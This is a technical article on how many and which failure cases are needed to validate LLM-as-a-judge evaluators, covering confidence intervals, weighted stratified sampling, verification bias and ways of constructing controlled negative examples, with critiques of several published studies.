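A team that only wants to show that the rate is high enough can use a one-sided 95% bound, which replaces 0.025 with 0.05. It then needs 29 failures instead of 36 to support a claim of 90%.

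The usual "plus or minus" error bar is useless here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that its standard error, √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), is zero when every answer is right. An evaluator that caught three failures out of three would get a detection rate of 100% with no uncertainty.

Bowyer and colleagues do not recommend the exact interval either, because it tends to be wider than necessary. They prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For three catches out of three, the lower limits are 44% (Wilson), 40% (Bayesian) and 29% (exact). For 36 out of 36, all three lie between 90% and 91%, so the choice of interval matters only when there are few failures. In that case, the exact interval seems safer, because it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval reaches 95% only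 on average across rates. For example, an evaluator that detects 43% of failures has an 8% chance of catching three out of three, and the Wilson interval for that result excludes 43%.

### From failures to expert labels

At a 5% failure rate, 720 labels will contain 36 failures on average. The number of failures in a random sample is random, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes, and 720 labels would contain fewer than 36 almost half the time. A team that wants a 90% chance of finding at least 36 should plan for about 875 labels.

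The figure of 36 also assumes that the evaluator misses nothing. Keeping the lower limit at 90% takes 54 failures with one miss and 70 with two. Even an evaluator with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 16% chance of catching all 36 failures. To give that evaluator an 80% chance of a lower limit of at least 90%, the validation needs roughly 250 failures, or 5,000 labels at a 5% failure rate.

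Medical researchers face the same problem with rare diseases, and usually choose a width for the interval before they collect data. Thulin gives a formula for the number of cases:

*n* = [2*z*²*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*z*√(*z*²*p*²(1 − *p*)² + *dp*(1 − *p*)) + *d*] / *d*²,

where *p* is the expected detection rate, *d* is the width of the interval and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an expected rate of 90% and a width of 10 points, the answer is 158 cases. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which advises on evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, has the same figure. Its table keeps the 158 cases fixed and raises the total sample from 790 people when 20% have the deficiency to 1,580 when 10% have it.

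*An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) extends such tables down to a prevalence of 5%. The label counts below come from that paper, and each failure count is 5% of the corresponding label count.

| Expected failure detection rate | Failures (labels) for a 20-point interval | Failures (labels) for a 10-point interval |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | not listed | 94 (1,880) |
| 90% | 44 (880) | 158 (3,160) |
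| 80% | 70 (1,400) | 264 (5,280) |
| 70% | 89 (1,780) | 341 (6,820) |

The false-alarm rate needs only 47 to 359 labels for the same widths, since almost every label helps to estimate it.

Bujang advises against recruiting thousands of people merely to prove that a test is 70% accurate, and thinks the effort is worthwhile only when earlier evidence suggests high accuracy. The advice also applies to evaluators, because it takes far fewer failures to show that an evaluator is bad than to show that it is good. If an evaluator misses four of the first ten failures it is tested on, the upper confidence limit on its detection rate is 88%, which rules out a rate of 90%. If it catches all ten, the lower limit is still only 69%.

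*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also starts with a small pilot of about ten labelled outputs per class. It then divides the remaining labelling budget between the classes, but the aim is a narrow interval for the system's accuracy. Its variance formula multiplies the uncertainty about the failure detection rate by the square of the failure rate, which is 0.0025 when 5% of outputs fail. The best division for estimating accuracy may therefore include very few failures, so a team that wants to know whether its evaluator detects failures has to set a separate target for how many to label.

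Having very few failures can also make the accuracy estimate unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to check whether recommended items matched entries in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, only three of the human-labelled items were not in the catalogue, so the judge's specificity was estimated from those three. When the study corrected the results for the judge's estimated errors, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.

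This arithmetic treats the failures as independent, but failures from the same source document, or copies of one kind of error, tend to be caught or missed together. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with related groups of questions and found that intervals that ignored the groups covered the true value too rarely. As a rough guide, 36 failures in 12 groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Catching all 36 would then support a lower limit of about 81% instead of 90%.

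Instead of collecting 720 expert labels to find 36 failures in a random sample, a team could deliberately alter 36 outputs to make them unacceptable. The result would then describe the evaluator's performance on altered outputs. The ANVIL study used three outputs altered in this way.

### Three negatives in the ANVIL study

Noviello and colleagues built ANVIL to turn the definition of a computing concept into an analogy and then into a short animation. In one example, a restaurant stands for the model-view-controller pattern in software design, with the kitchen as the model and the waiter as the controller. Eleven educators (eight university professors and three PhD candidates) rated the results for nine topics, including recursion, merge sort and hash maps. They scored each analogy from 1 to 4 on concept coverage (whether it includes the properties in the definition) and mapping strength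 (whether its correspondences are consistent). They also scored each animation on fidelity to the analogy and visual clarity.

Median ratings for the analogies were 3 or 4 on most topics and lower on binary search trees. Krippendorff's alpha among the educators was at most 0.15 on all four criteria, and most disagreements were between a 3 and a 4. Merging the ratings into two groups, 1–2 and 3–4, raised exact agreement to between 66.9% and 81.0%, but alpha was still at most 0.18. Gwet's AC1 was much higher, at 0.77 for concept coverage and 0.71 for mapping strength. Noviello and colleagues attributed the low alpha to one-sided labels and concluded that the educators broadly agreed on adequacy.

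The AC1 figures only weakly support that conclusion, because AC1 is high whenever nearly all labels are positive. If the 81% agreement belongs to concept coverage, which has the highest AC1, then about one rating in ten on that criterion was a 1 or a 2. Two raters who each gave low scores that often, but chose which analogies to mark down independently of each other, would agree about 83% of the time. The educators clearly liked most of the analogies, but it is much less certain that they agreed on which ones were bad.

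Noviello and colleagues wrote that, because the ratings were so one-sided, their evaluator "cannot be fully validated based on those outputs alone". They therefore generated three controlled negative examples, following earlier work on analogies that sound plausible but are incorrect. The evaluator, GPT-5.2, listed the properties in each definition, scored the analogy's treatment of each property from 1 to 4, and averaged the scores. The final score was the rounded average of three runs. Repeated runs reduce the noise in each analogy's score, but they do not increase the number of failures.

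Alpha between the evaluator and the experts' median ratings was 0.66 for concept coverage and 0.67 for mapping strength on the four-point scale. Merging the scores into two groups raised alpha to 1.00 for coverage and 0.81 for mapping strength. The evaluator then scored 50 more analogies, and 88% met the two-group threshold for coverage and 92% met it for mapping strength.

Noviello and colleagues made no negative examples for the animations. The educators had disagreed more about video quality, especially visual clarity, and realistic bad videos are hard to define because an animation can fail in so many ways. Instead, the researchers had a vision-language model reconstruct a screenplay from each finished video and an LLM judge compare it with the intended one. Of 50 videos, 94% met the threshold for scenes and 88% for visual elements, but only 52% for actions. The researchers use these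 scores to check whether a video follows its plan, not to measure how well it teaches. But analogies can also fail in many ways, and three negatives can represent only a few of them.

### What the added negatives do to agreement

The paper reports the alphas between the evaluator and the experts without the counts behind them, but a short calculation reproduces the 0.81. Suppose the evaluator and the experts both accept eight of the nine original analogies and disagree on the ninth. Alpha is then exactly 0. Add three failures that both reject, and alpha becomes

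1 − (23 × 1)/(17 × 7) = 0.81.

The only other split of the 12 items that gives 0.81 after rounding is the reverse, with eight agreed failures and three agreed acceptable analogies, which hardly fits the educators' ratings. Noviello and colleagues do not present this calculation, but it is consistent with the reported figure.

If it is right, adding the three negatives accounts for the whole rise in alpha from 0 to 0.81, and the evaluator's verdicts on the nine original analogies stay the same. The negatives may also explain the perfect alpha for concept coverage. If the evaluator and the experts accepted all nine originals, alpha would be undefined without the negatives and 1.00 with them.

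Each row of the next table starts from the same nine analogies, with one disagreement, and adds a different number of failures that both sides reject. The last column gives the exact lower limit for the detection rate on the added failures.

| Failures added, all caught | Alpha | AC1 | Lower limit for the failure detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 | none |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 2.5% |
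| 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 29% |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 54% |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 66% |

Adding a single failure raises alpha from 0 to 0.63, even though one case gives almost no information about the detection rate. AC1 barely changes, and falls slightly after the first few correct rejections. Alpha also depends on how many negatives the testers add, so it no longer measures agreement on the system's ordinary outputs. Reporting results for the nine original items and the three added negatives separately would avoid both problems.

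The four-point alphas have the same weakness. Suppose the evaluator and the experts give each of the nine originals a 3 or a 4, with the scores split fairly evenly, and agree on five of them. Alpha for those nine is about 0.15. Adding three negatives that both sides score as 2 raises the ordinal alpha to 0.69 for all 12. The reported 0.66 for concept coverage is therefore compatible with near-chance agreement about which originals deserved a 4.

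Alpha also treats a missed failure and a false alarm the same way. The one disagreement on mapping strength could be a false alarm, in which case the evaluator caught all three failures. It could also be a missed failure, if the experts and the evaluator both rejected one of the original analogies, perhaps the low-scoring one on binary search trees. In that case, the evaluator caught three of four failures.

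It also matters where the labels for the negatives came from. Noviello and colleagues do not state whether the educators rated these three analogies. If the educators did, the alphas measure agreement with experts on all 12 items. If the three were labeled negative because they were designed to be, the alphas measure agreement with the designers' intentions on a quarter of the items.

Three negatives can still provide useful evidence that an evaluator doesn't accept everything or reject at random. If the evaluator rejected exactly the three negatives on concept coverage and accepted the nine originals, the chance of picking those three by luck would be 1 in 220. It evidently responded to something that set the negatives apart. The detection rate for other failures is still uncertain, because its lower limit is 29% even if they are no harder to spot. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain,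 because its upper limit is 34% with no rejections among nine acceptable analogies.

That uncertainty also applies to the 50 further analogies, of which the evaluator rejected six (12%) on concept coverage. The true failure rate would be about 41% if the evaluator raises no false alarms but catches only 29% of failures, and it could be zero if all six rejections were false alarms.

Noviello and colleagues offer the evaluator as a way to select candidates and flag likely failures early, and do not claim that it replaces expert review. An evaluator with a modest detection rate can still save time when used this way, if teachers also check the analogies it accepts. ANVIL lets educators revise an analogy before it becomes a video.

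## Where can genuine failures be found?

A system that writes 10,000 summaries a month and fails 2% of the time produces about 200 failures a month. These are the errors the evaluator will have to catch, so they make better test cases than invented ones. To find more failures than a random sample would contain, a team can review outputs that are more likely than average to be failures, or make errors more common.

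Some teams already have genuine failures that an expert has labeled. If developers fixed the system's errors before building the evaluator, as in the workflow from *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, they can test the evaluator on the outputs that the expert rejected in the early rounds, provided they saved those outputs and didn't use them to write the evaluator's prompt.

### Looking where failures are likelier

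Several signals point to likely failures: a low score from the evaluator, disagreement between two evaluators, a user complaint, a failed automatic check, or a type of input that the system handles badly. Even a rough signal can save a lot of labelling. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) sorted 46,479 translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by their risk of error. A panel of language models then labelled 3,000 of them and found major errors in 140 of the 500 riskiest (28%), but in only 1.8% of a low-risk group. Finding 140 major errors by random sampling would have taken about 4,800 labels. Experts might have labelled some translations differently from the panel. The 140 were only about a tenth of the estimated 1,363 major errors in the whole collection, so most were in translations that looked safer.

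The evaluator's rejections are the least useful place to look for its mistakes, because reviewing them can reveal false alarms but not failures that the evaluator missed. Outputs it accepted with low confidence are a better place to look, but *Generative Active Testing* (2026) warns of "silent failures", errors that a model makes with high confidence and that reviewers miss when they check only the doubtful cases.

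Harder cases can be found where evaluators disagree. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, concentrated human annotation on summaries that popular automatic detectors disagreed about, on the grounds that labelling obvious errors has limited value. The resulting sample can't be used to estimate an evaluator's overall detection rate. Suppose two evaluators each catch 95% of all failures. When they disagree about a failure, exactly one has caught it, so their detection rates on those failures average 50%. Annotators also never see the failures that both evaluators accept.

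An automatic check can also miss many failures. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models turn word problems into mathematical optimisation models and the code to solve them. Experts reviewed all 6,292 outputs and judged 2,084 to be failures. A program that compared each final answer with the known one would have caught 1,504 of these. The other 580 reached the right number from a wrong optimisation model, which can happen if, for example, the language model turns "exactly two" into "at most two" and the change doesn't affect that problem's answer. A validation set built from failed checks would omit all 580, which are the failures a team most needs an evaluator to catch.

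### Weighting the failures

Suppose the evaluator flags 50 of 1,000 outputs as failures. Experts review all 50 and confirm 30. They also review 50 of the 950 unflagged outputs and find one failure. The evaluator caught 30 of the 31 known failures, but this 97% probably overstates its detection rate. The experts checked every flagged output and only one in 19 of the others, so they had far less chance of finding a failure that the evaluator missed.

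Stratified sampling with inverse-probability weights corrects for this:

1. Divide all the outputs into groups, or strata, and record the size of each group. Here the groups are flagged and unflagged.
2. Draw a random sample from every group and have experts label it. A small group can be labelled in full.
3. Give each labelled output a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number labelled in that group. This is the inverse of the output's probability of selection.
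4. Add up the weights of the failures instead of counting the failures.

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50/50 = 1 | 30 |
| Unflagged | 950 | 50 | 1 | 950/50 = 19 | 19 |

The one missed failure stands for 19, so the estimated detection rate is 30/49, or about 61%. Weighting also lowers the false-alarm rate. Experts accepted 20 flagged outputs and 49 unflagged ones, so the rate is 20/69, or 29%, without weights and 20/(20 + 49 × 19), or about 2%, with them. By the weighted estimates, the evaluator misses more than a third of failures and rarely raises a false alarm, whereas the raw figures suggest that it catches nearly all failures and raises many false alarms.

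Statisticians call a weighted total like this a Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that it estimates a system's average error without bias however the testers form the groups, as long as every group gets at least one label. A poor signal therefore wastes labels but doesn't bias the total. The detection rate is a ratio of two such totals, so it is only approximately unbiased, and the approximation can be rough when there are few failures.

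The 97% reflects verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. This bias is common in medicine because doctors usually order the definitive test only for patients whose first test looked abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the people with biopsies, the scan seems to detect 91% of cancers and clear 58% of healthy people. After correction with the same arithmetic as the weights above, it detects 57% of cancers and clears 91% of healthy people.

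The correction works only if selection within each group is random. If an expert picks the unflagged outputs that look suspicious, a weight of 19 is too high. User complaints raise a similar problem, because nobody knows how likely a user is to notice and report a failure. A team can still use complaints by dividing outputs into those with and without complaints and sampling at random from both groups.

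Without that design, sampling bias is hard to correct afterwards. *proxymate* (2026) describes a messaging platform that wanted to know how many accounts were scams. It had expert labels for about 42,000 accounts, but they came from a review queue in which flagged content was over-represented. The scam rate was 31.9% in the labelled sample and 3.0% after weighting. The weights varied so much that the paper presents 3.0% as the best available estimate, not the true rate. The classifiers under test did well on the flagged accounts but poorly on the wider population.

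### Where to spend the labels

The 61% estimate depends heavily on a single output. It would have been 100% if the experts had found no failures among the 50 unflagged outputs, and 44% if they had found two. The exact 95% interval for the number of missed failures is 1 to 99, so the detection rate on these 1,000 outputs could be from 23% to 97%.

Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but only 122 of its 435 participants had received the definitive examination, which found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when studies find so few misses.

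A low effective sample size is a sign that a few heavily weighted failures dominate the estimate. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it is about six for the 31 failures in the example. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a monitoring system that reports an effective sample size and warns users when a few violations dominate an estimate in this way.

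More labels help if they go to the unflagged outputs. If the experts reviewed 250 unflagged outputs and found five failures, the estimate would still be 61%, but the interval would narrow to between 43% and 79%. With only 100 labels available, the usual variance formula gives a split of about 90 unflagged outputs and 10 flagged ones. The unflagged outputs are mostly fine, but they get most of the labels because nearly all the uncertainty is about how many failures the evaluator missed.

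A second signal can make those labels more informative. Suppose another evaluator rejects 100 of the 950 unflagged outputs, and 15 of the 19 missed failures are among them. Experts review all 100 and find these 15, so each counts as one failure in the estimate instead of 19. They then sample 50 of the remaining 850. The estimated detection rate is 67% if they find no failures in that sample and 48% if they find one. In the original design, finding one failure instead of none lowered the estimate from 100% to 61%.

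Research on choosing which outputs to label, known as active testing, mostly aims to estimate averages rather than find failures. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's average error, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates the average human verdict while choosing outputs for review as it goes. To estimate average error, Liu and colleagues have a smaller model answer each question ten times, group the questions by how much the answers vary in meaning, and give more labels to groups where they expect correctness to vary more. With 70 labels, this reduced the estimate's squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. An older method that weights each question separately did no better than random sampling, because a question that the smaller model wrongly treats as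 easy can get an enormous weight.

How labels are divided between groups can matter as much as the signal. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimate of the model's accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when larger groups got proportionally more, because the equal split gave too many labels to small groups. A proportional split would also do well in the example of 1,000 outputs, where it would give 95 of 100 labels to the unflagged group.

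*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which outputs humans should label when validating an LLM judge. It draws 20 random subsets of outputs and computes how well the judge agrees with other language models on each. Humans then label the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the full set. On average, this estimated correlation and agreement coefficients with 18.7% less error than random selection, though the gain for Krippendorff's alpha was only 9.1%. Because the method looks for a representative subset, it would select very few failures from outputs with a 2% failure rate. It also beat stratified sampling that took equal numbers from each range of scores and did not weight the results, but this isn't evidence against weighted stratified sampling.

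### Making genuine errors more common

If the system rarely fails on any input, better sampling won't find enough failures. A team may have to elicit them by using a weaker model, choosing harder inputs, or withholding context. For example, a summariser might be given a patient's record without the laboratory results, while the evaluator and the expert get the complete record. Experts must still label the outputs, because even a weak model is often right.

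In *OptArgus*, Li and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro out of their benchmark because the 484 problems were too easy for them and would have produced too few failures to study. Both models can still fail on harder problems, but those would have taken experts much more effort to label. The 13 models they included had failure rates from 14.9% (Kimi-K2.5) to 86.6% (Qwen3-4b), so the benchmark has plenty of failures, but none from the two strongest models considered.

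A weaker model's errors can be much easier to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and then judge each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the gap wasn't simply due to the models failing on different problems. A team that tested Qwen2.5-72B on Llama's errors and then used it to judge Qwen3-32B's solutions would overestimate the evaluator's detection rate by a factor of four.

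Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the kinds of errors models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. Strong models tend to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks all had checkable answers, so the gap may be larger or smaller for clinical summaries or feedback to students.

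Weaker models may also make different kinds of errors. In *OptArgus*, Qwen3-4b produced 397 of the 675 outputs in which the code did not match the mathematical model. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus produced none, and most of their failures involved wrongly defined variables. An evaluator could therefore do well on the pooled code errors by catching Qwen3-4b's mistakes, which would not help a team that uses DeepSeek-v3.2.

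Harder inputs avoid some of these problems because the errors still come from the system in use. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong solutions that judges rejected. However, judges raised more false alarms on hard problems, because they often worked out their own answer for comparison, got it wrong, and then rejected correct solutions. A team that uses hard inputs to elicit failures should therefore measure false alarms on ordinary inputs.

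Subtle errors are also harder for people to label. *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of errors in image captions, used captions from leading models, whose mistakes were often hard to see at first glance. It needed a second round of review after crowdworkers labeled the captions, and it excluded captions that the annotators could not label reliably. The excluded captions may well include some of the errors hardest for an evaluator to detect.

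A team that can't get enough failures from its own system can elicit them from several models of different strengths and report the detection rate for each. If the rate falls as the models get stronger, the pooled rate is probably too high for the team's own system. The strongest model's rate is a better estimate, though it may still be too high.

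## How are controlled negative examples made, graded and checked?

A team that can't find or elicit enough genuine failures can make controlled negative examples by deliberately damaging acceptable outputs. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* because natural errors are rare, unpredictable and costly to label. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, has about 42,000 pairs of texts or agent transcripts, with one sound and one altered version in each pair. The testers know what the error is and where it is, so no expert has to search for it, but an expert still has to confirm that the alteration made the output unacceptable.

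### Ways to damage an output

The smallest alteration is a single edit. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in medical answers to see whether the scores would fall. In an answer about a child's ear infection, they replaced pain medicine "like acetaminophen or ibuprofen" with aspirin, which can cause a dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children. The rest of the answer stayed the same, so the edit is the likely reason for any change in an evaluator's verdict.

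For BUMP, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues published in 2023, human writers made 889 minimal edits to summaries of news articles, each adding one error from a list of seven types. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026), BUMP used human writers because errors written by language models differed systematically from human ones. That reason is weaker when the outputs being evaluated come from language models. But a model told to make an error may choose different errors from those it makes by accident, so neither human-written nor model-written errors are necessarily realistic.

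Testers can also work from a taxonomy, a list of error types with definitions, and plant each type wherever it fits. Farrow and colleagues use 13 types of medical error, including wrong diagnosis, missed contraindication (recommending a treatment that is unsafe for the patient) and under-triage (for example, telling someone with chest pain to wait a few hours).

Some outputs are wrong even though each phrase in them looks right. *ParallelPARC* (Sultan, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) includes plausible but wrong alternatives of this kind for analogies between scientific processes. One analogy compares bats' echolocation with submarines' sonar, since both involve sending out sound, receiving the echo and interpreting it. GPT-4 listed the events in the submarine paragraph in order, swapped two that must happen in a fixed order, and rewrote the paragraph so that the submarine interprets the echo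 before it emits any sound. The subject and vocabulary are the same, but the order of cause and effect no longer matches the bat's.

An omission removes something the reader needs. For example, an answer about the antidepressant sertraline becomes less safe without its warning against stopping the drug abruptly. A severity ladder is a series of versions of one output, each worse than the last. It might start with one wrong date and end with half a dozen false statements.

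### Which errors to include

The choice of negatives can determine the result of a validation. Sultan and colleagues gave each of their 310 analogies two negatives, a random paragraph on another subject (the easy one) and a reordered paragraph. They asked language models and crowdworkers whether pairs of paragraphs were analogous.

| | Accepted genuine analogies | Rejected random paragraphs | Rejected reordered paragraphs |
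|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 93% | 35% |
| Gemini Pro | 80% | 100% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 97% | 69% |
| FlanT5-small | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| People, without examples | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| People, after seeing past mistakes | 95% | 100% | 80% |

GPT-4 would have looked like a good evaluator of analogies if the test had used only random paragraphs, but it missed about two thirds of the reordered ones. These models are old, and newer ones would probably catch more. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' mistakes tend to be hard to detect, so subtle errors still belong in the test.

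A high rejection rate means little unless it is read alongside the first column. FlanT5-small rejected all the reordered paragraphs because it rejected nearly everything. The crowdworkers were also too strict at first, and the 80% they reached later is based on only ten reordered paragraphs.

Omissions are hard to detect because they add nothing false to the text, so an evaluator has to know what should have been there. Checking each claim in an answer against outside evidence doesn't reveal missing claims. Farrow and colleagues excluded both of their omission types when they tested a checker that works this way.

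Scoring by rubric can miss omissions too. Farrow and colleagues planted errors in OpenAI o3's answers to questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with a separate physician-written rubric for each conversation. GPT-4.1 then graded each original answer and its altered version against the same rubric. Across all 13 error types, the score stayed the same for 58% of the altered answers and rose for 11%. The next table shows four of the types. Its second column comes from clinicians who reviewed nine altered answers of each type, with two reviews per answer.

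| Error type | Reviews that found it could change diagnosis or management | Score fell | Score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 73% | 24% |
| Treatment error | 94% | 61% | 34% |
| Omission | 94% | 34% | 56% |
| Dosage error | 100% | 20% | 69% |

The clinicians all thought that the dosage errors mattered, but only a fifth of these errors lowered the score. Rubric authors can anticipate that an answer should send a patient to hospital, but they can't easily list every dose that an answer might mention. If the testers had planted only under-triage and treatment errors, they would have overestimated how well the rubrics worked.

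When testers invent a taxonomy of errors, they tend to include the ones that are easy to imagine. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the taxonomy in *FormalRx* from real errors in translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They reviewed about 2,000 faulty translations by hand, grouped the errors, and revised the groups until new cases rarely brought new types. The final 28 types include some that an outsider would be unlikely to think of. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a translation can look right and mean something else.

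Qiu and colleagues measured which kinds of facts language models most often get wrong. Numbers and dates were prominent among them, so the team made altering numbers one of its three main kinds of edit. Farrow and colleagues took their error types from published reports of mistakes by medical models, and a panel of clinicians then revised the list.

A taxonomy of this kind still covers only failures that somebody has seen, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It may also fit one system better than another, since models can differ in the kinds of errors they make, as they did in Li and colleagues' study. A team that borrows a taxonomy should therefore compare it with any genuine failures from its own system. It should also report results separately for each error type, because a pooled detection rate depends on how many examples of each type the testers chose to make.

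### The EURECOM severity ladder

Gharsallah and colleagues, at the French institute EURECOM, built a pipeline that turns one correct answer into four increasingly corrupted ones:

1. A language model paraphrases the reference answer. This correct version is A0.
2. A grammar parser marks phrases that carry facts, such as objects, dates and quantities. It skips the subjects of sentences, because replacing them could change what the whole sentence is about.
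3. The pipeline drops any phrase that shares a content word with the question, which keeps the altered answers on topic.
4. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the pipeline keeps a set share from the top, for example 80%.
5. The pipeline deals these phrases into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important ones, and shuffles the groups.
6. A language model replaces the phrases in one group with plausible but false alternatives, which gives A1. It then alters another group in A1 to produce A2, and continues in the same way to A4.

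In the last step, the model is prompted to replace phrases with others of the same kind, such as one gas with another or one country with another. Phrases it must leave unchanged are in a different type of bracket from those it must replace.

One example answers the question "Who did the United States win its independence from?" with a short paragraph about Independence Day.

| Level | Main changes added at this level |
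|---|---|
| A0 | None |
| A1 | The adoption of the Declaration moves from July 4 to August 5, 1776 |
| A2 | The year becomes 1781, and a vote "two days earlier" becomes "several days earlier" |
| A3 | The federal holiday becomes "an unofficial event", the adoption becomes a proposal, and the vote moves from July 2 to August 2 |
| A4 | The country becomes the "United States of the Colonies", and British rule becomes Spanish rule |

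Two weaknesses limit what this example can test. The first three corrupted versions still give the correct answer, Britain, so whether A1 is a failure depends on the rubric. A teacher marking only the answer might accept it, but an encyclopedia editor would not. A1 also contradicts itself. It still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and places the vote "two days earlier, on July 2", so an evaluator could notice the error without knowing any history.

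The ladder also measures severity by the number of altered facts, not by how much each one matters. The pipeline shuffles the groups, so the most serious error can appear at any level, and here it appeared last.

Gharsallah and colleagues compared the pipeline with a human expert, who also wrote five versions for each of 20 questions. Two evaluators saw the expert's and the pipeline's version of each level side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose the one that better fitted the intended level, or rated both good or both bad. Nearly all the A0 pairs were ties, so the main analysis covers the 80 pairs from A1 to A4. Gharsallah and colleagues report that 82.5% of these were ties, and that the pipeline was not worse than the expert by more than a margin they had set in advance.

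The 82.5% share of ties makes the evidence look stronger than it is. By the published counts, both evaluators called both versions good in only 32 of the 80 pairs. The 82.5% also includes 34 pairs in which one evaluator called both good and the other preferred one version. Cohen's kappa between the evaluators was 0.113. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most choices fall in one category, but these evaluators picked the same option for only 41 of the 80 pairs.

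The evaluators also compared corrupted answers with each other, which doesn't show that an expert would reject either one. They had no specific instructions for edited answers that kept their core meaning. Gharsallah and colleagues give an example, an altered answer to "Who breaks a tie in the US Senate?", but don't know how common the problem is.

In the main experiment, the pipeline produced 500 answers from 100 questions that people had typed into Google. Six LLM judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 with the reference answer in view. Three other evaluators split the text into separate claims, checked each one, and calculated a score from the results. One of these was the factual correctness measure in RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, run with GPT-4o-mini. The other two used an open model to separate the claims and a small specialised model to check them.

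Kendall's correlation measures how well the scores follow the ladder. It is −1 if the score falls at every step. The LLM judges ranged from −0.70 to −0.86 and the claim-by-claim evaluators from −0.94 to −0.96. Without tied scores, −0.86 would mean that 93% of pairs of answers were in the right order, and −0.95 about 98%. The fairest comparison is between the two uses of Llama 3.3 70B, which reached −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only separated the claims.

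These results don't show that claim-by-claim evaluation is better in general. The ladder defines severity as the number of altered facts, which a claim-by-claim evaluator comes close to counting. An LLM judge that gave two answers the same low score because both contained a serious error would do worse on this test. All six judges were also small or older open models, so the gap may not hold for current ones. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee a high failure detection rate, because an evaluator can rank all five versions correctly and still accept every one if its cut-off is too low.

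### Labels for difficulty and harm

Qiu and colleagues instead told the models that made the errors to make each one obvious, moderate or subtle. In an obvious example, an Israeli music duo becomes Norwegian. In a subtle one, a song spends 28 weeks in the charts instead of 29. The models under test detected 87.5% of the obvious errors, 76.7% of the moderate ones and 81.6% of the subtle ones, so the labels did not match the difficulty. One reason may be that the subtle texts sometimes contain more errors. The song example has six, including an invented magazine report, while the duo example has three.

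Difficulty labels are more reliable when they are measured. MedHallu, a 2025 benchmark that pairs correct medical answers with false ones, rates each false answer's difficulty by how many of three strong models failed to detect it. When Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score these pairs with a general rubric, the correct answer scored higher in 88% of the easy pairs, 81% of the medium pairs and 51% of the hard pairs.

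Harm should be labeled separately from how difficult an error is to detect. Multiplying a dose by 100 adds only two zeros to an answer, so the error is easy to overlook, but it could be fatal. If a ladder combines difficulty and harm in one scale, a low score for such an answer could mean either that the evaluator detected the error or that it rated the harm correctly.

### Checking each example

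Farrow and colleagues put their planted errors through a series of checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Gemini-3.7-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna independently decide whether an error type fits the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that discusses medication. The error goes ahead only if both models agree.
2. Another model plants the error and declares what it changed.
3. A program checks the size of the edit. A dosage error may remove or change at most six tokens (words or parts of words) and add at most six. An omission may remove any number within a limit on length, but add only three. The program also tries to rebuild the altered answer from the declared changes, to catch undeclared ones.
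4. GPT-5.6 Luna checks that the intended error is present, that it could affect diagnosis or management, and that the answer still reads fluently.
5. If an answer fails, the model that planted the error gets one more try with feedback. After a second failure, the pipeline discards it.
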